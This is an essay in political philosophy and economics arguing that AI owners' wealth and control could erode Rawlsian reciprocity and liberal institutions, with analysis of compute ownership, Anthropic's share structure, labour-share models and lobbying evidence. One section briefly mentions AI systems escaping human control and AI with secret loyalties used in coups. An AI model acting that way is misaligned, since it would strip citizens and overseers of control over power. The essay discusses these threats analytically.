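# Political power in the hands of AI owners: reciprocity and stability in liberal societies

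## The argument in outline and the ideas it takes from John Rawls

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. AI owners are the people and firms that hold the legal rights to, or control in practice, the models and the computing facilities that run them. Political power is the ability to decide, or reliably to shape, a society's binding rules. Researchers disagree about how much political power AI owners would have if a society came to rely on advanced AI, but many take the question seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, has a separate risk category for the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI.

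One argument in political philosophy connects the political power of AI owners to the survival of liberal institutions: equal basic rights, the rule of law, competitive elections, and limits on government and private power. Its factual premises come from the political economy of democracy, and its moral premises come from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who asked what terms free and equal citizens could accept from one another and why they would keep supporting a society that offered those terms.

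### The five premises

1. Advanced AI moves income from workers to its owners.
2. Owners can turn wealth and control into political power.
3. Terms of cooperation set under such inequality fail reciprocity, meaning that some citizens could not reasonably accept them as free and equal people.
4. Institutions that fail reciprocity lose citizens' willing support.
5. Liberal institutions need that support.

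Therefore, unregulated distribution of advanced AI destabilises liberal institutions. Distribution is "unregulated" when the market and existing property law determine who owns AI, who has access to it and who receives its returns.

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions, and evidence about wages, profits and lobbying bears on them. Premise 3 is a moral judgement. Premise 4 is a claim about how people behave when their institutions treat them unfairly, and premise 5 is a claim about what keeps liberal governments in place. The conclusion needs all five, but losing some would weaken the argument more than losing others. If premise 4 is false and people put up with unfair institutions indefinitely, it would still follow from premises 1 to 3 that the society is unjust, though it would last, as many unjust societies have. If premise 1 is false and wages hold up, AI owners might still gain power by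 controlling a system on which everyone else depends, so part of premise 2 would survive.

The conclusion is also limited. Destabilising institutions means making them more likely to fail, perhaps only somewhat, and the five premises don't count against private ownership of AI under different rules.

Versions of the early premises appear in the literature on AI risk. On premise 1, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the effects of a large fall in the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work. Without redistribution, most income would come from rents on capital and land, and people who own neither would find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working. On premise 2, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that corporations have long lobbied to weaken the laws that restrict them, and warns that AI could give them enough control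 over politics to drown out citizens' voices. Both passages are forecasts rather than measurements, so the argument is uncertain too.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think that forecasts of this type have a poor record. Marx also saw capital piling up in few hands and predicted a crisis. They argue he was wrong because trade moves resources away from whoever held them first and because democracies built welfare states. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, and neither dominates its global market today. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an early lead in AI as permanent, but it is weaker against the argument above because much of this history involves regulation. The United States broke up Standard Oil, and welfare states tax and spend. The record supports the view that liberal societies can correct concentrated ownership while their legislatures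 and courts are free to act. Premise 2 is that AI owners could take some of that freedom away. Goldstein and Salib also expect liberal institutions to need updating, "perhaps radically".

### What Rawls contributes

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) looked for principles of justice to settle how a society should divide the benefits and burdens of living together. In the opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, he describes society as a cooperative venture in which people's interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Cooperation gives everyone a better life than they could have alone, but each person prefers a larger share of the proceeds to a smaller one.

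Rawls applied these principles primarily to the basic structure, meaning the main political and economic institutions taken together as one system. He did so because the basic structure shapes what people can expect from life from the start, before they have done anything to deserve more or less. His examples of major institutions include the legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, and private property in the means of production, the last of which matters a good deal for AI.

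To find the right principles, Rawls proposed a thought experiment, the original position. Representatives of all citizens must agree on the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether the people they represent are rich or poor, talented or not, religious or not, so nobody can tailor the rules to his own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* adds that no party can threaten another or hold out longer for a better deal. In real bargaining over the rules for AI, the owners of systems that everyone needs would be able to do both.

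The veil also hides the society's level of economic development, so the parties cannot choose one set of principles for an industrial economy and another for an automated one. They do know that there is moderate scarcity, enough to go around but not enough for everyone to have all they want. The exercise would still have a point if very productive AI ended the scarcity of many goods, because AI could hardly end the scarcity of influence over government, which one person can have more of only if others have less.

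Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in their final form. The first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least-advantaged members of society. Philosophers call this last condition the difference principle.

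Equal liberties take strict priority over the second principle, and within that principle, fair opportunity takes strict priority over the difference principle. So a government may not restrict some citizens' basic liberties in return for faster growth, even if the growth would make those citizens richer.

The parties try to secure "primary goods" for the people they represent, meaning things that citizens need whatever their plans in life. The five kinds are: basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, by which Rawls meant the recognition from institutions that gives people a sense of their own worth. Since money is only one of these goods, a citizen who receives a comfortable income from a tax on AI profits could still be short of the others.

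An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the difference principle works. It compares four possible economies by the average lifetime income of three groups. The last column adds the mean across the groups, assuming they are equal in size.

| Economy | Least advantaged | Middle | Most advantaged | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 12,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 40,667 |
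| C | 30,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| D | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 206,667 |

The difference principle favours C, where the poorest group does best. D is more than twice as rich on average, and two of the three groups would prefer it, but its poorest group has 10,000 less than C's.

In a fifth economy, E, AI owners average 50 million, the middle group 110,000 and the poorest 40,000. Everyone is richer in E than in C, including the poorest, so the difference principle favours E if income is all that counts. A society with extraordinarily rich AI owners could therefore pass this test if its transfer system were generous enough. A Rawlsian objection to E needs another basis, most naturally the first principle. Rawls took that principle to require the fair value of the political liberties: similarly able and motivated citizens should have roughly equal chances of political influence,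 whatever their wealth. If the owners can use their 50 million to shape the law, E violates the first principle, and because that principle takes priority, no increase in the poorest group's income can make up for the violation. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2, since the Rawlsian objection to E would be much weaker if wealth from AI stayed out of politics.

Premises 4 and 5 also come from Rawls. In *Justice as Fairness*, he writes that a scheme of cooperation must be stable, which for him includes people willingly acting on its basic rules. He later distinguished stability for the right reasons from a mere balance of power. He also thought that the division of advantages should encourage everyone to cooperate willingly, since nobody could have a satisfactory life without the cooperation of others. Advanced AI challenges this reasoning because owners whose machines do the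 work may need very little from their fellow citizens. It is not obvious how much reciprocity, a word Rawls used in more than one sense, would then remain.

### Do principles of justice apply to AI?

Rawls wrote little about technology. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a philosopher who works at the AI company DeepMind, counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice*. But Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles now apply to AI because it has become part of society's basic structure.

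Gabriel begins by claiming that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, practices in which people and technology shape one another. Courts use algorithms to assess who should get bail or parole, banks and insurers use models to decide whom to serve, and welfare agencies use them to decide who is eligible. In each case the software changes the practice. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. When a credit-scoring system labels a customer a risk and the lender prices the loan accordingly, the higher price makes default more likely, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change the bridge.

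Gabriel then applies two tests from Rawls. Under the first, which concerns background justice, a practice needs regulation if many separate choices would otherwise add up to inequalities that threaten citizens' equal standing. For example, unregulated market forces could make some people so poor that they would have to accept whatever arrangement the rich and powerful offered them. The second test is whether a practice has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life. Gabriel thinks the systems he describes meet both tests. He concludes that those who deploy them owe the public a justification that goes beyond private goals, and that the systems must respect basic liberties, support fair opportunity and do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. He adds that private innovation followed by redistribution is not enough, because some inequalities, especially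 those that affect self-respect, are easier to prevent than to compensate for.

Most of Gabriel's examples are tools that institutions use to make decisions about people, whereas the five premises are about who owns advanced AI and who receives the income from it. His background-justice test still applies quite easily to questions of ownership and income. The citizen who must accept whatever the powerful offer is close to the citizen of premise 3.

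An older view holds that all this is a category mistake. As Lechterman describes it in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, principles of justice apply to the background rules of social and economic life, not directly to individuals, firms or particular technologies. On this view, a company that obeys fair rules has no further duty to make its products promote equality, and if it tries, it may be taking over a responsibility that belongs to the public. Rawls gives the view some support, since he warned that his principles "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations". The worry is easiest to see in small cases. For example, it probably does not make sense to build Rawls's entire theory into the design of a consumer text messaging app, a case that *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) considers.

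This seriously weakens the claim that an AI model must itself satisfy the difference principle. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, call it an open research question how far AI is part of the structure of society at all. The five premises don't depend on the answer, because they are about rules, namely property law, tax law, competition law, and whatever law governs access to computing facilities. In 1971 Rawls listed private property in the means of production among the major institutions, and advanced AI would clearly be a means of production. So one can accept the older view in full and still hold that a society acts unjustly when it leaves the distribution of AI to the market.

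Gabriel notes that Rawls left the media out of the basic structure but still thought that society must organise them in a way that protects the fair value of the political liberties. An AI company could likewise be outside the basic structure but subject to limits that protect that structure. It is harder to classify companies whose private decisions about price and access affect people as deeply as legislation does. For them, the distinction between a firm and a background rule is unclear, and Rawls admitted that his concept of the basic structure was somewhat vague.

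### How the argument differs from fears of AI takeover and of coups

Two better-known arguments also end with power in the wrong hands. In one, AI systems themselves hold the power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists an autonomous AI system that escapes meaningful human control among threats to national security. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) describes a slower route, in which people come to rely so much on vast and inscrutable models that power lies more with the systems than with those who deploy them. The five premises instead assume that AI does what its owners want, and they locate the problem in that obedience. Making AI systems obedient would therefore remove the danger of takeover but would not affect premise 1.

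In the other argument, people use AI to seize the state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part. AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to a single leader, or with systems that have secret loyalties. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A coup is an illegal event, and defenders can look for the conspirators.

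The argument from reciprocity does not assume that AI owners conspire or break the law. Himmelreich and Lim retell the philosopher Iris Marion Young's example of how lawful conduct can add up to injustice. Sandy, a single mother, faces eviction because a developer has bought her building. She finds a flat far from her job and spends her savings on a car to get to work. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may end up homeless. Everyone she dealt with followed the law and may have treated her decently. In a similar story about AI, nobody intends to weaken democracy. Firms automate because their competitors do, investors buy shares in whatever earns the most, and a legislature keeps taxes low so that data centres will not move abroad.

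The three dangers can reinforce one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar treats deliberate power grabs and the reshaping of wealth as separate dynamics, but worries most about scenarios that combine them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also distinguishes an intentional coup from power that companies build up gradually, and describes a hypothetical case in between, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system. What begins as harmless mission creep ends with their using the system to consolidate power. The dangers still call for different remedies. Better control of AI systems addresses takeover, and better security and oversight inside AI companies address coups, but neither changes who receives the income.

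The lawful version also has a burden of proof that the other two lack. A successful coup is plainly a disaster for liberal institutions, but societies have stayed liberal despite having large fortunes and influential companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power among people while working as its operators intend, but holds that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Premise 2 partly answers this, since AI owners would have most reason to influence the legislatures, regulators and courts that would have to correct the problem.

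## Who owns advanced AI and how its income could reach the owners

Premise 1, that advanced AI moves income from workers to its owners, could be false in two ways. Ownership might be so widespread, or competition among owners so fierce, that no small group gains much. Or human work might keep its value even when machines can do it, leaving little income to move. The present ownership of AI is relevant to the first possibility, and the economics of automation to the second.

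### Ownership, control and access

Several parties usually have rights over the same AI service. Suppose a law firm uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its Amazon cloud account. Amazon owns the chips and the data centre. Anthropic owns the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The law firm owns none of this and has only access, which is permission to use the product on terms that others set.

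Legal ownership is the right to sell a thing, to exclude others from it and to keep what it earns. Control is the practical ability to decide what it does. For computing capacity, the two often belong to different companies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic and OpenAI own only a small part of the capacity they use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The developer decides what the chips compute, while the owner collects the rent and decides who gets the next data centre. Ownership figures are therefore a poor guide to use, which Epoch AI began to estimate separately in *Introducing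 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Unlike chips, weights cost almost nothing to copy. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Anyone with a copy can run it, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back, so the legal owner of such a model can exclude hardly anyone from using it. But a copy is useless without chips, and a downloader who has no data centre will probably rent space in one, quite possibly from one of the same five companies.

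"AI owners" therefore includes cloud companies as well as developers. Within each company, it includes both those who receive the profits and those who make the decisions, who may be different people.

### Shareholders and controllers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale, sets out five classes of share.

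| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | One share, for a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | One share, for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
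| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Voting power at Anthropic has almost nothing to do with how much of the company someone owns. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), but neither has a vote. The co-founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but their votes come from the Class F share. Each could give away 98% of their equity and still have a say in how the Class F votes are cast (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Even a very large gift of shares would therefore spread Anthropic's income without spreading control of the company.

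The founders' control has limits. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Anthropic's arrangement is elaborate, but separating votes from money is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* also lists Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap as founders with extra votes.

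Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic even without votes, because Anthropic depends on them. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee. Anthropic also warns investors that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first.

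Under these arrangements, income from AI reaches owners in several ways. Amazon receives rent for its chips, a fee on sales, and any increase in the value of its shares in Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private holdings rose in value by $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly because of its Anthropic stock. These are paper gains, which reflect what investors expect Anthropic to earn and could vanish if those expectations change. Shareholders of AI customers also benefit when a firm replaces staff with AI, because the firm keeps whatever it saves on wages after paying for the service.

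The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company because it appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft had about 27%, and investors and current and former employees had the other 47%. New investment has probably diluted those stakes since. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports one such round in November. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public.

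A charity's wealth is supposed to benefit the public, so whether charitable ownership refutes premise 1 depends on what the charity does with that wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's grants for 2025 at about $41 million, or about 0.025 percent of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had only just received shares in that form and couldn't easily have sold them. But a board that the public does not elect would still decide who benefits from them.

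### Will a few companies keep the market to themselves?

Today's owners might not keep their lead for long. That depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, in a natural monopoly C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a question costs a tenth of a cent. One firm answering a trillion questions spends $2 billion. Two firms splitting those questions spend $3 billion in total, because each has to train a model.

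Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic. Scholars who fear monopoly also point to a feedback loop in which a popular product collects more data from its users, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

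Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer both arguments. On costs, they say that the fixed cost should be judged against the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market of that size can support several such models. Followers also spend much less than leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Critics reply that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but say that the next company need not repeat that research, because it now exists.

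They expect followers to keep up for two reasons. First, they cite an estimate that improved methods halve training costs every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends far less than the leader ends up only slightly behind.

As for the feedback loop, they argue that user data no longer matter much. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that succeeded. Good practice problems are scarce, but engineers can write them without having any customers. They acknowledge that data from people at work could become important again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Finally, customers have different tastes,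 so someone who likes Claude's prose and ChatGPT's mathematics may pay for both.

The evidence on open-weight models mostly supports them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government institute's estimate of four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they can see. Even on the longest estimate, a leading company has less than a year to charge monopoly prices for a new ability before a free model matches it.

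There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Open-weight competition lasts only as long as companies that spend heavily on training keep giving the results away. A lead of a few months would also be worth more if AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors. Finally, fixed costs have grown since Goldstein and Salib chose their examples. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon come to at least $231 billion. That spending is spread over a decade, and much of it will pay for answering customers' questions, but it counts as a fixed cost because Anthropic owes it regardless of use.

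Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to the market for models. They call the markets for chips and cloud computing "somewhat concentrated", noticeably more than the market for models, and take no position on how they will develop. The chip market also shows signs of competition, with AMD, Intel and Google all challenging Nvidia. *Liberalism Forever* adds that an owner who hoards a valuable resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers. Still, five companies' share of computing capacity rose by eight percentage points in under two years, while competition among models was intense.

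Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which competition protects everyone else from the owners. World output grows from $110 trillion to $672 trillion a year by 2045. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition cuts their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a grocery store's. Each earns $100 billion a year in profit, a smaller fraction of world output than Google's profits are today, and wealth inequality falls.

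The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out most of the money. If four companies take in $40 trillion and keep $400 billion, they spend the other $39.6 trillion, mainly on computing and energy. That money goes to the owners of chips, data centres, power stations and land, who would pay little of it out in wages in a highly automated economy. Goldstein and Salib concede that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains, but the problem would remain even if no company had monopoly power. Competition lowers prices, which helps everyone who buys things, and it determines which owners of capital get paid, but not how income is divided between capital and labour.

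### How income moves from wages to capital

Economists study that division with a production function, a formula that gives total output Y for any amounts of capital K and labour L. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

A is the general level of technology and a sets the weight of capital. The important number is s, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of workers. Above 1, the two replace each other fairly easily. Below 1, each needs the other. In a competitive market, firms pay for capital and labour according to what one more unit of each would add to output, and capital's share of income is then

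aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose a = 0.4, and capital per worker rises from 1 to 100. At the start K and L are equal, so the owners of capital receive 40% of income whatever s is. If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and 100^0.5 = 10, so their share rises to 0.4 × 10 / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or about 87%. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and 100^−1 = 0.01, so their share falls to 0.004 / 0.604, or about 0.7%. If s = 1, the formula takes a different form and their share stays at 40%.

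| Elasticity s | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wage | Total income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | × 1.7 | × 2.7 | × 0.03 |
| 1 | 40% | × 6.3 | × 6.3 | × 6.3 |
| 2 | 87% | × 21 | × 4.6 | × 46 |

With s = 2, workers' share of income falls sharply while their wage more than quadruples, so premise 1 is ambiguous. The model doesn't support the premise if it means that workers become poorer, but does if it means that they receive a much smaller part of a much larger total, whenever s is above 1 and capital grows faster than labour. The rest of the argument needs only the second reading, because premise 2 concerns relative wealth. A citizen whose pay has quadrupled can still lose a contest for influence to someone whose income is 46 times what it was.

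*Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a CES function like the one above to model what happens when AI capital grows without limit. If capital and labour are ordinary substitutes, with r between 0 and 1, labour's share of income, which Stiefenhofer treats as a measure of "human economic power", tends to zero. The wage itself rises without limit under the paper's own formula. The paper states that the wage falls to zero, but its proof works only if r is greater than 1, which would make the elasticity of substitution negative.

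How much a shift from wages to capital affects inequality depends on who owns the capital. If everyone had an equal stake, each person's share of total income would stay the same. But suppose 1% of people own 90% of the capital and do no paid work, while everyone else owns the remaining 10% and does all the work. When capital's share of income is 40%, the top 1% receive 36% of all income, about 56 times as much per person as the others. When capital's share is 87%, they receive 78%, about 356 times as much per person, even though nobody has cheated, formed a monopoly or cut a wage.

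The value of s seems to have been low for most of the modern economy. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, reports that most estimates are well below 1, which economists used as evidence against Thomas Piketty's claim that capital tends to concentrate among ever fewer people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this with the example of hammers. When there aren't enough hands to use all the hammers, hammers become less valuable and hands become more valuable, so the accumulation of capital has been self-correcting. But Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this correction, since machines will no longer need people to operate them, and they think ever-increasing inequality is the likely result.

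The economist Anton Korinek puts the same change into a formula. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes three periods by what was scarce in each. Before industrialisation the scarce factor was land, and population grew until wages only just kept people alive. In the industrial age machines multiplied faster than people, so labour became the bottleneck, and average wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Once AI and robots can do everything that people can, Korinek writes output as

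Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is the work that machines do. Because L and M simply add together, an hour of human work is worth exactly as much as an hour of equivalent machine work. If machines did 99 times as much work as people, people would receive 1% of the payments for work of either kind. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that every standard model of automation sends the labour share towards zero if automation goes far enough, and compares the outcome to the fact that the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians.

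On this view, past estimates of s are correct for tools, so they are good evidence about an economy in which AI helps lawyers and much weaker evidence about one in which it replaces them. Korinek also makes a strong assumption, that robots will soon do the physical work too. Advanced AI, as premise 1 uses the term, only has to do most valuable *cognitive* work.

### Could wages hold up anyway?

The most common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a unit of computing capacity can produce 100 contracts or 100 lesson plans in an hour, and a person can produce one contract or four lesson plans. The machine gives up one contract for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only a quarter of one, so it makes sense for the person to write lesson plans. If contracts sell for $8, a lesson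 plan is worth $8 too, and the person earns $32 an hour by writing four.

The reasoning correctly shows that people would still have something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. If new data centres push the price of a contract down to ten cents, the person still has a comparative advantage in lesson plans but now earns 40 cents an hour. That would buy as many contracts as before, but probably not a meal, because food and housing need land and energy that more data centres cannot supply. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages while computing capacity is scarce, but not once the machine time needed to do a person's job costs less than the person needs to live on. While it is scarce, computing capacity also earns its owners high rents.

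A different reply is that some work will stay human. If AI can design a medicine in a minute but a nurse must still give every injection, nurses become the bottleneck and their pay rises. This is the economy with s = 0.5, in which abundant capital earns almost nothing and workers take nearly all the income. One essential task might be enough if everything else depended on it. Physical work is the obvious candidate until robots improve. The reply fails if robots learn to give injections or patients can switch to pills. It also fails for most people if the remaining jobs are few or need rare talent, since only a small group of nurses would then be rich. Lawyers and accountants who lost their jobs would also compete for nursing work and bring the pay down.

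Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted that coal miners would give way to ultrasound technicians. Economies have repeatedly created jobs that earlier forecasters could not imagine, so failing to name the jobs of the future proves little about whether they will exist. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they add that AI could favour small businesses if it reduces the money and staff needed to start one. Both points are reasonable replies to forecasts that today's AI will cause mass unemployment. But people got the new jobs of the past because machines could not do them. If AI can learn a new job as soon as it appears, and do it more cheaply than a person can, creating new jobs no longer helps workers.

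The last reply doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Customers may want a human teacher, priest or musician because the person is human, as some collectors pay for an original painting when a perfect copy is available. If machines make everything else, labour's share of income is roughly the share of spending that goes to human services. If people spend a larger share of their income on these services as they get richer, the labour share could settle well above zero even after full automation. Forethought's essay discusses this possibility, which the standard models ignore.

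It fails if people stop caring about the difference, or if the rich prefer to invest. In the economy with s = 2, the owners of capital make most spending decisions, and any money they put into more machines is not spent on music lessons. Wages would then depend on the tastes of a small group. The musicians might live comfortably, but their dependence on that group is an odd basis for cooperation among equals.

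### Wages and employment so far

Studies of actual labour markets cover AI far weaker than premise 1 assumes, and their results differ. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The effect was mainly on the number of jobs, with little effect on pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours. It finds no significant effect in any occupation and rules out average effects larger than 1%.

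The two findings are compatible. A company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of its existing employees, and beginners are a small share of the workers in any average. Other research links firms' use of AI to higher total employment, even in occupations that seemed likely to lose jobs, but most such studies cover only particular industries, tasks or occupations.

For now, the labour share of whole countries is an even less sensitive measure. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 at about $50 billion a year, less than a twentieth of one percent of world output. Ten companies of that size could double their revenue without changing the world's labour share by even one percentage point. A fall in the labour share would probably appear earlier in the accounts of ordinary employers, as lower wage bills and higher profits.

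Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its flotation and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion, so investors evidently expect these companies to earn much more than a grocer's margin. Korinek lists share prices among the signs to watch for human-level AI, but warns that financial markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. High valuations are also compatible with s below 1 and healthy wages, if investors expect AI to sell well as a tool. The better test of premise 1 will be what happens to pay in a job that AI can do unaided for less than the worker's cost of living.

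## How ownership of AI could become political power

A rich person has political power only if their money reliably changes what a government does. AI owners could gain this power in four ways: by spending on elections and lobbying, by making the state dependent on their investment, taxes and technology, by influencing what citizens read and hear, and by replacing the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The first three have precedents, since railway magnates lobbied legislatures and threatened to invest elsewhere, and press barons campaigned for the politicians they liked. But no earlier industry could offer rulers a substitute for nearly all the people who might refuse to help them.

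### Election spending and lobbying

Suppose a state legislator proposes a law that would cost AI companies money. The companies can lobby against it, or they can fund a super PAC, an American campaign committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC buys advertising against the legislator at the next election. Other legislators notice, and some drop similar bills before anyone has spent any money in their own districts, so the threat leaves very little evidence of its effect.

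All this is ordinary business power. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the AI industry's super PACs followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that built a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted stricter rules and gave money to allies in both parties. AI adds more money and a stronger motive. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy investment in computing has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

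The best-known evidence that wealth already shapes policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

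The opinions of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, affluent citizens and interest groups kept their apparent influence, but average citizens lost almost all of theirs. The government adopted about 45% of changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only about 18% of those that one in five supported.

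Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, replied that the opinions of the rich could predict policy without causing it. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of the rich support three proposals, and 70%, 50% and 30% of middle-income people support the same three. A government that adopts the proposal middle-income people like best will make the same choice as one that listens only to the rich. Enns found that even where the two groups' preferences differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed middle-income people and ignored the rich.

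Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* Majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. This is far from oligarchy, although people on low incomes did noticeably worse.

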